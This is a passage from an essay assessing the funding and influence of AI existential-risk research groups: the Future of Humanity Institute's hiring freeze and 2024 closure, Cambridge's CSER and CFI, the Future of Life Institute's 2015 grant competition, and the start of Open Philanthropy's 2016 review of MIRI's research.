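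The Research Scholars Programme started in 2018 under Cotton-Barratt. FHI had found that most job applicants' interests were too narrow, so it paid promising young researchers to spend two years at the institute exploring research topics. FHI also began to fund doctoral students at Oxford. The two younger researchers who worked with Evans were research scholars. So were Fin Moorhouse, who now studies the transition to very powerful AI, and Carla Cremer, who became one of FHI's sharper critics. Cremer thinks that much of FHI's research was poor and perhaps harmful, because it treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers when the same institutions and incentives produce all of them. The programme probably brought some people into the field who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but many applicants were already interested in its questions and might have found another way in.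 It took new scholars for only about two years, until a hiring freeze.

*The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk for a general audience, came out in March 2020. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted it at the United Nations in 2021, and Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. In 2021 FHI staff also helped write *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, which a government minister mentioned favourably in a speech. FHI's staff had access to people in power, but it is hard to point to a decision that this access changed. Open Philanthropy can claim credit for some of the time Ord spent on the book, but not for recruiting him, because he was one of Bostrom's earliest hires.

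### The freeze

Oxford never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. Research money mostly pays salaries, and FHI could hire only through the Faculty of Philosophy, which had little administrative capacity for hiring. According to Sandberg, it was almost impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines or anyone without a conventional academic career. Even small sums were slow to arrive. Staff once counted 308 emails that they had to read and write before they could use a minor grant that its funder and the university had both approved.

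In 2020, the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. It occasionally relaxed the ban after negotiation, but the effect was severe because most staff had contracts of two or three years. The university made it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone, so Bostrom used short contracts to take chances on unusual candidates, and renewed only about 30% of those contracts. This system works well when an institute is always recruiting, but under a freeze, most of the staff will be gone in about three years even if nobody resigns in protest. By June 2022, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

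The faculty's rules caused other problems. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI and wanted to extend it to the whole world, to warn of a second wave. A donor offered to fund the expansion, but it never happened because the university found the grant too complicated to accept, partly because it would have paid software engineers outside Oxford.

FHI's staff believed that the faculty was trying to stifle them, but they had made themselves hard to work with. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI in its earlier years, recalled that it constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. Staff travelled without filling in risk assessments, and once left the faculty to pay the monthly bill for a guest's forgotten SIM card. In his August 2021 resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that he delegated badly and put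 his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, which Bostrom thought set FHI back about a year with the administration.

Open Philanthropy also tried to help by asking the university's vice-chancellor, at FHI's request, to give the institute more independence. According to FHI staff, the appeal was poorly received. Staff, who were reluctant to give up the university's name, considered moving to the physics department, joining a college or leaving Oxford, but none of these plans worked out.

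### The closure and the old email

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. A university IT worker who had come about one researcher's computer told him that FHI was closing. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

In its closing notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Sandberg accepted part of the blame on the institute's behalf, writing that it had put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound to others, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

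Oxford has said much less. It told Ough that it regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided on that basis to close the institute. A spokesperson called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers, according to *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell. Bostrom says the university told him that it did not have the capacity to manage FHI. This is believable, given how much trouble a single grant could cause. Yet within four months Oxford announced a new laboratory for "big-picture thinking" about AI in the same faculty, with entirely different staff. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional Oxford group with similar interests, also outlasted FHI. The faculty seems to have objected more to the way FHI operated than to its subject.

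A scandal in 2023 is another possible explanation. That January, Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, because he had heard that a critic was about to publish it. In the email he had said he believed black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He apologised and said he completely repudiated the email, but some of his staff found the apology insensitive. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

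Press reports differed widely in how much weight they gave the email. Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, a repost of a Guardian story, features it prominently and also describes the investigation and the criticism from other groups. Cherwell listed it among FHI's controversies, along with the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire with close ties to FHI's circle, but did not call it the cause of the closure. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* attributed the closure to bureaucracy and did not mention the email. Anthony (2024), in *‘Eugenics on steroids’*, wrote that the institute had shut down without warning. That fairly describes the announcement, but the institute had been shrinking for about three years.

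The freeze began more than two years before Bostrom published the email, so the email cannot have caused it. Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had not influenced the closure either, and Oxford has not disputed his account. The email may still have made FHI harder to save. For much of 2023 the suspension barred Bostrom from contacting his colleagues or doing any FHI work, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else. Few people would also have been willing to defend FHI that year against a faculty that already wanted to be rid of it. Most of the detail comes from Ough, whose sources mostly worked at FHI and whose magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy, so the faculty's case may be stronger than it looks.

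### Where the staff went

Most of the senior researchers stayed in the field. The jobs listed below come from accounts published in 2024 and 2025, so some people may have changed jobs by late 2026.

| Person | Work at FHI | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Director | Principal researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative |
| Toby Ord | *The Precipice* | AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, according to one account; Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, according to another |
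| Fin Moorhouse | Research scholar | Forethought |
| Anders Sandberg | Existential risk and the distant future | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Stockholm |
| Stuart Armstrong | Technical safety | Co-founder and chief mathematician of a start-up that is trying to build safe AI |
| Eric Drexler | AI services and nanotechnology | Research on AI governance and strategy |
| Jan Leike | Technical safety | Anthropic, after leading alignment work at OpenAI |

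Dozens of others work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Some later started or ran other institutions. Ó hÉigeartaigh became the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Jason Matheny founded the Georgetown think tank that received Open Philanthropy's largest grant. These careers are probably the strongest evidence that FHI shaped the field, but we don't know how they would have gone without it, since the institute chose people who already cared about the subject. Those who joined AI companies may have made them safer, more capable or both.

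### Early money and late money

The £4.2 million that FHI received up to 2016 paid for *Superintelligence*, the 2008 book and conference, the first technical hires and much of the reputation that later attracted Open Philanthropy. The money would have been hard to replace, because ordinary funders did not want to fund the subject and private donors apart from Martin gave less than £1 million in those years. Losing £1 million in 2008 could easily have ended FHI.

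The £14.9 million from Open Philanthropy paid for most of the governance team's growth, the research scholars and a share of *The Precipice*. These were good results, but they were easier to get in other ways, because by 2018 several institutions in the field could employ such people, and the governance team did well after it left the university. Each pound probably achieved much less than Martin's had, even before counting the money that Oxford never spent. Sandberg does not say how much was left unspent or what happened to it. If Open Philanthropy got it back, the main loss was the work that FHI could have done with it.

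Sandberg's lesson is that long-term money with few conditions is worth more than a large sum. The 2018 grant had few conditions and was the kind of support FHI's staff had wanted for years, but their employer would not let them use it. Open Philanthropy could have found some warning signs before it gave the money, since FHI had quarrelled with the university's administrators for years. By 2019 the staff saw the danger too, and many of them named the administration when they listed things that might destroy the institute. It might have been better to make part of the grant depend on FHI finding a home outside the faculty, as GovAI did three years after the grant.

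## Cambridge's two centres, from 2012

Cambridge opened a centre for existential risk in November 2012, seven years after Oxford, and a second centre, on AI, in 2016. Both were still running in 2026. They got most of their money from foundations outside the small circle of AI safety donors, and they spent much of it on subjects other than advanced AI.

### A small donation and a long wait

Huw Price, who held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair in philosophy, and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with Tallinn. They wanted to "steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" toward securing humanity's long-term future, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*.

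Tallinn began with close to $200,000, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, which was enough to open a centre but not to staff it. CSER announced that Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, a New York investor, had then added money for workshops, publicity and grant applications. One application, to the European Research Council, ranked highly but failed in the final round. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*, almost three years after the centre was founded.

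Much of the money for hiring probably came from one grant of $2,744,668, which ran from October 2015 to September 2018. The grant, described in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, aimed to work out how people should assess and manage extreme dangers from new technology, and to greatly expand the community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who knew about them. The foundation also hoped the work would substantially reduce the risk of human extinction.

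CSER grew from one researcher to eight in a year. It complained in its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) that most of its grants did not allow it to hire administrators or project managers, and that it was badly short of both. It also acknowledged that its first successful bids leaned toward philosophy and social science, partly because of who its leaders were.

### The Leverhulme grant

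Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had moved from FHI to run CSER, developed the proposal for the second centre there. The Leverhulme Trust, which had asked universities for "bold, disruptive thinking", gave £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which Price directed. Cambridge led it, with branches under Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Russell at Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the money to create about ten postdoctoral jobs. He thought the grant's ten-year term mattered a great deal because it let talented people expect a lasting career in the subject.

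The £10 million is a modest sum for four universities over ten years, but the trust would probably have spent it on another academic subject if CSER had not applied. The same is probably true of the Templeton money. If so, Tallinn's $200,000 helped bring in nearly $18 million that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, a very large return.

Tallinn can't claim all the credit. Price and Rees had the standing at Cambridge that a new centre needed, and the subject had become more respectable by 2015. *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and in January 2015 CSER had helped organise a conference on the future of AI (CSER, 2015), which Tallinn also funded. The return also depends on what the two centres did with the money.

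### How much of the work concerned advanced AI

A reasonable estimate is that a fifth to a quarter of CSER's work was on AI. Besides Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre had seven researchers in 2016. Of these, only Yang Liu worked mainly on AI, studying how an advanced system should make decisions. The others worked on biotechnology, disaster law, population ethics, the culture of science and methods for spotting or classifying catastrophes. Two of the centre's ten research priorities that year were about AI. Later reports, such as the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, list AI as one of four research areas, along with biological risks, the environment and the management of extreme risks in general.

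This was what CSER had promised. Its founders and the Templeton foundation wanted to study extreme risks as a class, and a donor who cared only about AI had little reason to expect more.

CFI worked on AI throughout, but much of its research was about systems already in use. Price described ten projects in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. One was about how to align AI reliably with human values. Others dealt with fairness and interpretability in machine learning, AI and democracy, and the stories people tell about AI. CFI's researchers also studied how to measure what AI systems can do. In 2019 they ran the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI systems attempted tests adapted from research on animal intelligence, such as finding food hidden behind an obstacle. This kind of work bears on advanced AI because regulating a dangerous ability requires a way to detect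 it.

Present-day ethics seems to have become a larger part of the centre's work since then. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* lists literary studies, media studies and design among the centre's disciplines. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, the centre's parent body, announced two assistant professors as recent arrivals at CFI. One designs technology for health and wellbeing, and the other, Lucius Caviola, studies the effects of AI on society and the psychology of moral decisions. The Leverhulme grant covered both long-term and short-term questions, so this work is within its terms, but it means that the £10 million paid for much less research on existential risk than one might expect from the amount.

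### The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

The best-known product of the Cambridge centres is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018. It came out of a workshop that CSER and FHI organised. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER headed its list of 26 authors, some of them from OpenAI.

The report covers attacks on computers, on people and property, and on public debate. AI can make old attacks of each kind easier or new ones possible. For example, a criminal who writes convincing fraudulent emails by hand has to choose victims carefully, but with a program that writes them, he can target thousands of people at once. The report advised researchers to think about misuse before they publish, and suggested that some results might need a risk assessment first. This went against a strong custom of openness in AI research.

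*Existential Risk*, Cambridge's statement for the same 2021 research assessment in which Oxford described FHI, made large claims for the report. A House of Lords committee and a programme led by the US Department of Homeland Security had both cited it, each in a footnote. The report also led to workshops on propaganda and false information with the government's defence laboratory and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

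In early 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text, because it feared that people would use it to deceive others. Cambridge says OpenAI was following CSER's recommendation and that the decision changed behaviour across the field. The timing fits, but OpenAI's own staff had helped write the report, so the company may already have held this view before the workshop. Cambridge's supporting evidence is a testimonial from a manager at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI companies and nonprofits, who could not have known for certain why OpenAI acted.

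The report probably made the delay easier to defend and prompted other developers to discuss the question. CSER later worked with the Partnership on AI on more detailed advice about publication. AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best work to themselves, so the report probably deserves only a little of the credit or blame for their later secrecy. CSER shares that credit with FHI, which supplied the first author and half the organisers.

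### Parliament and other governments

CSER's clearest effect on British politics concerned future generations and had little to do with AI. In 2018 Natalie Jones, then a Cambridge doctoral student, and her co-authors proposed a parliamentary group to speak for future generations. CSER's researchers set one up with members of both houses and ran its office for the first year. The group's coordinator told Cambridge that the group would not exist without the centre's research. John Bird, a member of the House of Lords, said the same of his campaign for a Future Generations Bill.

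These testimonials come from friendly sources, but they are believable and unusually specific about what would have happened otherwise. The effect was modest. A group of this kind is an informal club with no power to make law, and the bill was still a draft when Cambridge wrote its statement. The group held five events on managing technological risks, where CSER's researchers spoke, and it advised some civil servants.

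Other claims in the statement are weaker. Cambridge says the centre had "a significant influence" on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, but the evidence it lists is a copy of CSER's own advice, which doesn't show that the Commission used it. Cambridge also credits the centre with influencing FLI, although Tallinn co-founded both. Its most impressive example is a 2014 workshop at the Vatican that partly informed Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment. Partha Dasgupta, the Cambridge economist who helped organise the workshop, later chaired CSER, but it took place more than a year before CSER's first postdoctoral researcher arrived.

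The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits CFI's research and lobbying with prompting governments and AI businesses worldwide to introduce measures on AI governance. The university credits CSER in nearly the same words. The two centres worked together on AI policy, so their achievements are hard to separate, and some may be counted twice.

The people may matter more. Jess Whittlestone worked at both centres before leading AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks. It grew out of the Oxford and Cambridge circle, and researchers from both universities contributed to its report *Future Proof*. In July 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity reported that members of CFI were at an EU scientific panel. Establishing whether any of these people changed a policy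 would require a closer study of particular decisions.

### After the founding grants

CSER warned in 2016 that its funding would end in September 2018. It found smaller replacements in time. In March 2018 the Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge, awarded it £668,145 over five years toward salaries, according to the trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018). Templeton World Charity Foundation gave it another $1,606,435 in 2019, a little under 60% of the foundation's first grant, according to *Explore the projects we’ve funded*. The new project treated the first as a successful pilot and again covered many dangers, including pandemics, biodiversity loss and malicious uses of AI. EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* also reports more than $200,000 from the Tallinn-backed Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022.

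These grants and Tallinn's first donation total roughly $5.7 million. If about a quarter of that went to AI, CSER spent around $1.4 million on all its AI work, including its part in the malicious-use report.

The centre has been less successful at keeping directors. Ó hÉigeartaigh was running it on an interim basis when CSER (2023) named Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, to take over that July. S.M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, climate change and AI, replaced Connelly in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. In May 2026 the centre was helping to launch an open course on nuclear weapons. Avin is still there, and of two recently appointed assistant professors, one specialises in AI and the other in infectious disease.

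Both centres have belonged to the Institute for Technology and Humanity since it launched in November 2023, the date given in the directory entry *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. The institute also includes a third centre, which develops AI for human benefit. In 2026 the three centres had 53 people, 27 of them academics. The institute runs master's and doctoral programmes, and its newest academics teach on them.

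CFI now has the harder task of continuing after its Leverhulme grant. Counting from the centre's launch in October 2016, the grant ran out in about October 2026, though the first researchers were due to start six months after the launch and some of the money may last longer. Ó hÉigeartaigh said in 2015 that the centre would build longer-lasting funding on top of the grant. The university has given it academic posts and a place in a larger institute, and its new executive director, Rachel Adams, also runs a think tank on AI governance. It is unclear whether CFI can keep up the same amount of research. Cambridge no longer lists Oxford among CFI's partners, perhaps because Bostrom's institute has closed.

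### Why Cambridge's centres outlasted Oxford's

Research on human extinction has continued at Cambridge for more than a decade, which supports the view that the subject alone did not cause FHI to close.

The way the Cambridge centres worked probably helped them survive. Sandberg wrote that FHI tried to shield its researchers from ordinary academic pressures, whereas CSER accepted more of them. By 2016 CSER had joint projects or discussions with Cambridge groups in synthetic biology, food security, machine learning, law and politics, all of which had some reason to want it to continue. Its grants paid for named projects of a familiar kind. Both centres have since started teaching students, which makes them part of the university's normal business and harder to close.

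But Cambridge never faced quite the same problem. CSER had a full-time team of about fourteen, roughly a third the size of FHI's at its largest, and never had to spend a grant nearly as large as FHI's last big one. Nobody knows how Cambridge's administrators would have handled that much money, or a director as impatient with procedure as Bostrom. Personalities could explain most of the difference, because there are only two universities to compare.

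Survival is also a poor measure of what a donation achieved. The habits that kept CSER on good terms with its university also tied it to grants for philosophy and social science, and left it with few people working on AI. FHI's record on AI is much stronger, so a donor in 2012 who cared only about advanced AI would probably have done better giving to FHI, even knowing it would close.

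## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 research programme

FLI hosted the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that CSER helped to organise. FLI was about a year old and run almost entirely by volunteers under Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By the end of the month Elon Musk had promised it $10 million, which it used to start the first open competition for research grants in AI safety.

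### From a conference to $10 million

The conference brought together 79 people. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the conference's three big results as an open letter, a document setting out research priorities, and Musk's gift. The letter called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. More than 8,600 people signed it, including the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

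Musk gave the signatures as his reason for donating. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He added that he agreed with them. Given his worries about DeepMind, he would probably have spent money on AI safety anyway, but the conference probably led him to give some of it to academics.

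The conference was inexpensive. Tallinn paid for all of it, and FLI spent roughly $145,000 (about 5% of $2.9 million) on all its conferences in 2015. If Tallinn deserves even a tenth of the credit for Musk's gift, he brought in several times what he spent.

### Choosing 37 teams

FLI planned to give out $6 million of Musk's money in its first round of grants. Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $105 million. Expert reviewers read the initial applications, FLI invited some applicants to submit second-stage proposals, and a panel met in late June to choose among them. FLI had 16 reviewers in all. On 1 July it announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight.

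Open Philanthropy, which watched the process closely, thought the panel was strong and its decisions good. It was less happy with the planning. Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible, and FLI would not let universities take more than 15% for overheads. FLI also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Three awards came to between $98,000 and $100,000, so some applicants evidently adjusted their requests in response, although most of the winning projects received more than $100,000.

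These conditions may have harmed the programme. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were partly why. It also thought this might help explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning. Going by their summaries, only two projects planned to work with deep learning directly: Fuxin Li's, on predicting when a deep network will be wrong ($121,642), and Kaj Sotala's, on teaching AI systems human concepts ($20,000). This was a serious gap, because the powerful systems of the following decade were deep learning systems.

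The people running and judging the programme knew many of the applicants. Daniel Dewey helped to administer the competition while working at FHI, which won the largest award. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, which disclosed this and several similar ties. Stuart Russell, who won the largest award for a single project, was the lead author of the priorities document on which FLI had based the competition. About a third of the money went to FHI, MIRI and two other organisations in the same circle, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality. It would have been hard to find qualified judges without such ties in a field this small. But the rejected proposals are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the panel favoured applicants its members knew.

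### Where the money went

The awards in FLI's list add up to $6.7 million. FLI itself has given the total as $7.1 million in its annual reports and as $6.5 million in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Some projects could fit under more than one heading, but their summaries suggest roughly this split:

| Kind of work | Awards | Amount | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
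| Technical research | 23 | $3,806,883 | 57% | Manuela Veloso, robots that explain their decisions |
| Strategy centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% | Nick Bostrom, a joint centre for Oxford and Cambridge |
| Policy, law, ethics and economics | 5 | $655,210 | 10% | Heather Roff, human control of autonomous weapons |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% | Jacob Steinhardt, a summer programme for gifted school students |
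| Forecasting and setting priorities | 4 | $293,930 | 4% | Katja Grace, AI Impacts |

Much of the technical work was close to what the winners already did. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, for example, had a tool for proving that aircraft collision-avoidance systems are safe, and received $200,000 to extend it to systems that use AI. The awards were less risky because the winners knew their subjects, but some of the money therefore paid for research that another funder might have supported.

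### Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000

Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. They and their colleagues concluded, partly from their own judgment, that $6 million would leave out a number of promising proposals. They had reason to be careful about FLI's judgment, because FLI was asking them for money while advising them on the quality of the applications, and because they found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's polling of reviewers had implied.

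Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Open Philanthropy staff then attended the June panel and focused on the proposals whose funding depended on the size of the budget. They settled on $1,186,000 because that would fund every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group.

A condition on Musk's gift made Open Philanthropy's extra money more useful. FLI had to spend his $6 million at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted about the same amount each year, but some needed only one or two years. If FLI filled the first year's budget with a mixture of long and short projects, it would have money left over in the third year. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for short projects without this problem. Its staff also looked for short projects that could run for longer on the same money, and many of the applicants they approached agreed to the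 change. Without this work by the staff, some of these applicants might have received nothing.

A second funder's effect is rarely this clear. When several donors give to an institute's general budget, as they did at MIRI, nobody can say which paper or salary a particular donor paid for. In this programme, Musk's contribution was capped, a panel had judged the proposals, and Open Philanthropy knew roughly which ones would go unfunded without its grant. That grant was enough for eight projects at the average award of about $149,000.

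However, Open Philanthropy did not publish the names of the extra projects, so outsiders cannot trace their results. Some winners might have found money elsewhere, and FLI was holding back $4 million of Musk's gift for later work, which might have reached a few of the rejected applicants. FLI also had less reason to ask Musk for more once it knew in May that another donor would help, though Open Philanthropy thought he was unlikely to agree.

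Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the programme's money but should get credit for less than a sixth of its results, because the extra projects this money made possible were presumably the ones the panel liked least among those it funded. But Open Philanthropy cared about more than those projects. It worried that good academics whom FLI turned away might lose interest in the subject for good, and it wanted the first competition of this kind to go well. It was pleased enough to give FLI another $100,000 in general support.

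### What the awards produced

The Future of Life Institute counted 43 published, peer-reviewed papers from the programme by the end of 2016. That count is slightly too high, because the list in its *2016 Annual Report* includes working papers and a technical report. Nearly half of the 32 research projects had no paper on the list, although most of them had been running for only about sixteen months.

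AI Impacts, one of the smallest projects, may have given the best value. Grace wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI would together pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. The project planned to compare the computing power of the brain with that of supercomputers, and to look for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. It became better known for its surveys of AI researchers, which its proposal summary did not mention. In May 2017 Grace, Owain Evans and others published the first large one, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* A later survey, in October 2023, had answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Grace was still answering questions about the surveys on the AI Impacts blog in October 2025.

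FLI deserves only part of the credit for this. Its grant was due to run out eight months before the first survey appeared, and the later surveys needed other funding. Other people had polled AI experts before, so somebody would probably have done it again. The surveys also measure what researchers expect, which may be wrong. But less than 1% of the programme's money kept a very small project going long enough to become a regular source of evidence on a question that matters to every funder in the field.

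Russell's $342,727 grant helped pay for a 2016 paper on what researchers now call assistance games. In these games, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows, so the robot has to work it out from what the person does. Assistance games became the central idea of the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy funded later that year. Russell was already committed to the subject and would very likely have developed the idea without FLI. The grant also supported a paper on helping AI systems plan further ahead, which would ordinarily be called capabilities research.

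Evans, at Oxford, received $227,212 to study a related difficulty. A program that learns what people want by watching them usually assumes that they act sensibly. If a man always leaves his tax return until midnight on the last day, the program will infer that he likes doing it then. Evans and two colleagues designed a method for inferring what someone wants that allows for procrastination and ignorance. They finished their first two papers in 2015, within months of the award's start, so they had probably begun the work before the money came.

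Percy Liang of Stanford received $255,160 to make AI systems fail less often and detect their own failures. One of his group's 2016 papers describes a system that answers only when the answer is certain to be right, and otherwise responds that it does not know. In 2017, Liang and Pang Wei Koh published *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, which describes how to trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it. They used a single trained system to estimate mathematically how removing each example would change the prediction, because retraining the system without each example in turn would take far too long.

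In one test, Koh and Liang trained a program on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They had deliberately removed most of the children from the data, so that three of the four who remained had returned to hospital. The program made many mistakes about other children. When they traced one of these mistakes, their method picked out those four children, each at least 30 times as influential as any of the other patients. This is useful safety research, and the paper acknowledges FLI's award, along with a fellowship from Microsoft. Liang later received much more money from Open Philanthropy.

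Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, received only $50,000. He wanted to design systems that would do what a human supervisor would have told them to do, even when no supervisor was watching. FLI had listed no papers from this award by the end of 2016, but the award had paid for some of his time on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which became far better known than most of the papers FLI did list.

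The strategy centre is harder to judge. In the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, Bostrom said it would work on "the long-term impacts of AI" and on policy. FLI credited it with two papers by the end of 2016, both from FHI. One was the paper on safely interruptible agents, and the other was Bostrom's study of when openness among AI developers is dangerous. The $1.5 million seems to have done more to support FHI than to create a lasting joint institution, and the Leverhulme grant soon gave Oxford and Cambridge a much larger one. The money was still valuable to FHI, which did not yet have Open Philanthropy's support.

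Three other awards had little visible result. Seth Herd of the University of Colorado received $98,400 to test whether an AI with brain-like motivations would keep its original goals as it learned. Michael Webb of Stanford received $76,318 to work out the best tax policy for an economy in which machines do most of the work. Bart Selman of Cornell received $24,950 to estimate how quickly AI could go from human level to well beyond it. FLI's report for 2016 lists no papers from these researchers and does not mention them in its account of the year's research. They may have published later, since economics papers in particular can take years. Together, the awards cost just under $200,000, about 3% of the total, so a few failures of this size are a reasonable price for trying many ideas.

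### Did it make safety respectable?

FLI's boldest claim is that it helped make AI safety a mainstream subject, and the list of winners gives this some support. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, and Veloso was a past president. Francesca Rossi was president of the body that runs one of the field's largest international conferences. A young researcher who wanted to work on safety could now point to all three. By the end of 2016 the awards had also paid for 15 workshops and five university courses.

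But accepting a grant is weak evidence that someone has changed their mind, especially when the grant pays for work close to what they already do. The open letter is also weak evidence, because it was mild enough that a researcher could sign it while thinking only of unreliable software or self-driving cars. Its leading signers had also signed before Musk donated, and he donated because of them, so some of the respectability that people credit to the programme must have existed already.

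AI safety may have become mainstream by the summer of 2016, a year after the awards, but the part of it that concerned very powerful AI had not. Ariel Conn, who worked at FLI, watched all four of the White House's public meetings on AI that summer. She recalled in an interview (Conn, 2016, in *Transcript*) that researchers often stood up to insist that the talks should cover only short-term issues.

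Progress in AI was changing minds at the same time. In February 2015 DeepMind published a program that had learned to play many Atari video games about as well as a person, and in January 2016 it published one that could beat a professional at Go. These results gave researchers who had thought of advanced AI as science fiction a reason to reconsider, independent of FLI's work.

In June 2016 Amodei, Christiano and several others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper describes accidents that could happen with ordinary machine learning and avoids arguments about superintelligence. For example, a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office or try to wash somebody's pet. The paper sets out five such problems and proposes experiments on each. Google's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), which introduced the paper, complained that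 most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Many academics probably felt the same way, and the paper gave them problems they could work on without having to believe in a coming catastrophe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still describes the original list as commonly cited.

FLI had a small part in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), although the paper looks like a rival explanation. It acknowledges Christiano's award and cites the open letter, and Amodei had helped to read FLI's applications the year before. Still, the paper would probably have appeared without FLI, because Google supported the work and two of its authors had already written about safety informally. FLI's own *New AI Safety Research Agenda Google Brain* (2016) describes the paper as part of a wider trend.

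The programme probably brought forward academic acceptance of AI safety by a year or two, more through the conference and letter than through the grants. Rapid progress in deep learning would soon have forced AI researchers to address the subject anyway. The grants mattered more to individual researchers and small projects with few other sources of funding. By mid-2016, however, FLI was praising Google and OpenAI for leading the work on safety, and companies could offer researchers salaries and computing power that a $149,000 university grant could not match.

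## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute under Open Philanthropy and after, 2016 to 2026

MIRI was among the winners of FLI's competition, but it still relied mainly on private donations when Open Philanthropy began to examine its research in 2016. Karnofsky, who had argued against giving to MIRI in 2012, now led Open Philanthropy. The organisation gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and about $14 million more by 2020. At the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders gave up on the research they had been most excited about. Three years later, their main work was trying to persuade governments to stop the race to superintelligence.

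### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best work of the previous 18 months. It preferred work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would add. MIRI sent five papers or results. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

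Amodei, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make advanced AI safer. He, the advisers and Open Philanthropy's leaders then met for a day to compare impressions.

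Open Philanthropy's advisers mostly found the institute's work difficult but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on getting a theorem-proving program to reason about itself. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. The institute had spent $1.65 million in 2015, and Open Philanthropy compared its total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

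The advisers also doubted that these problems were crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if, within 20 years, deep learning produced transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

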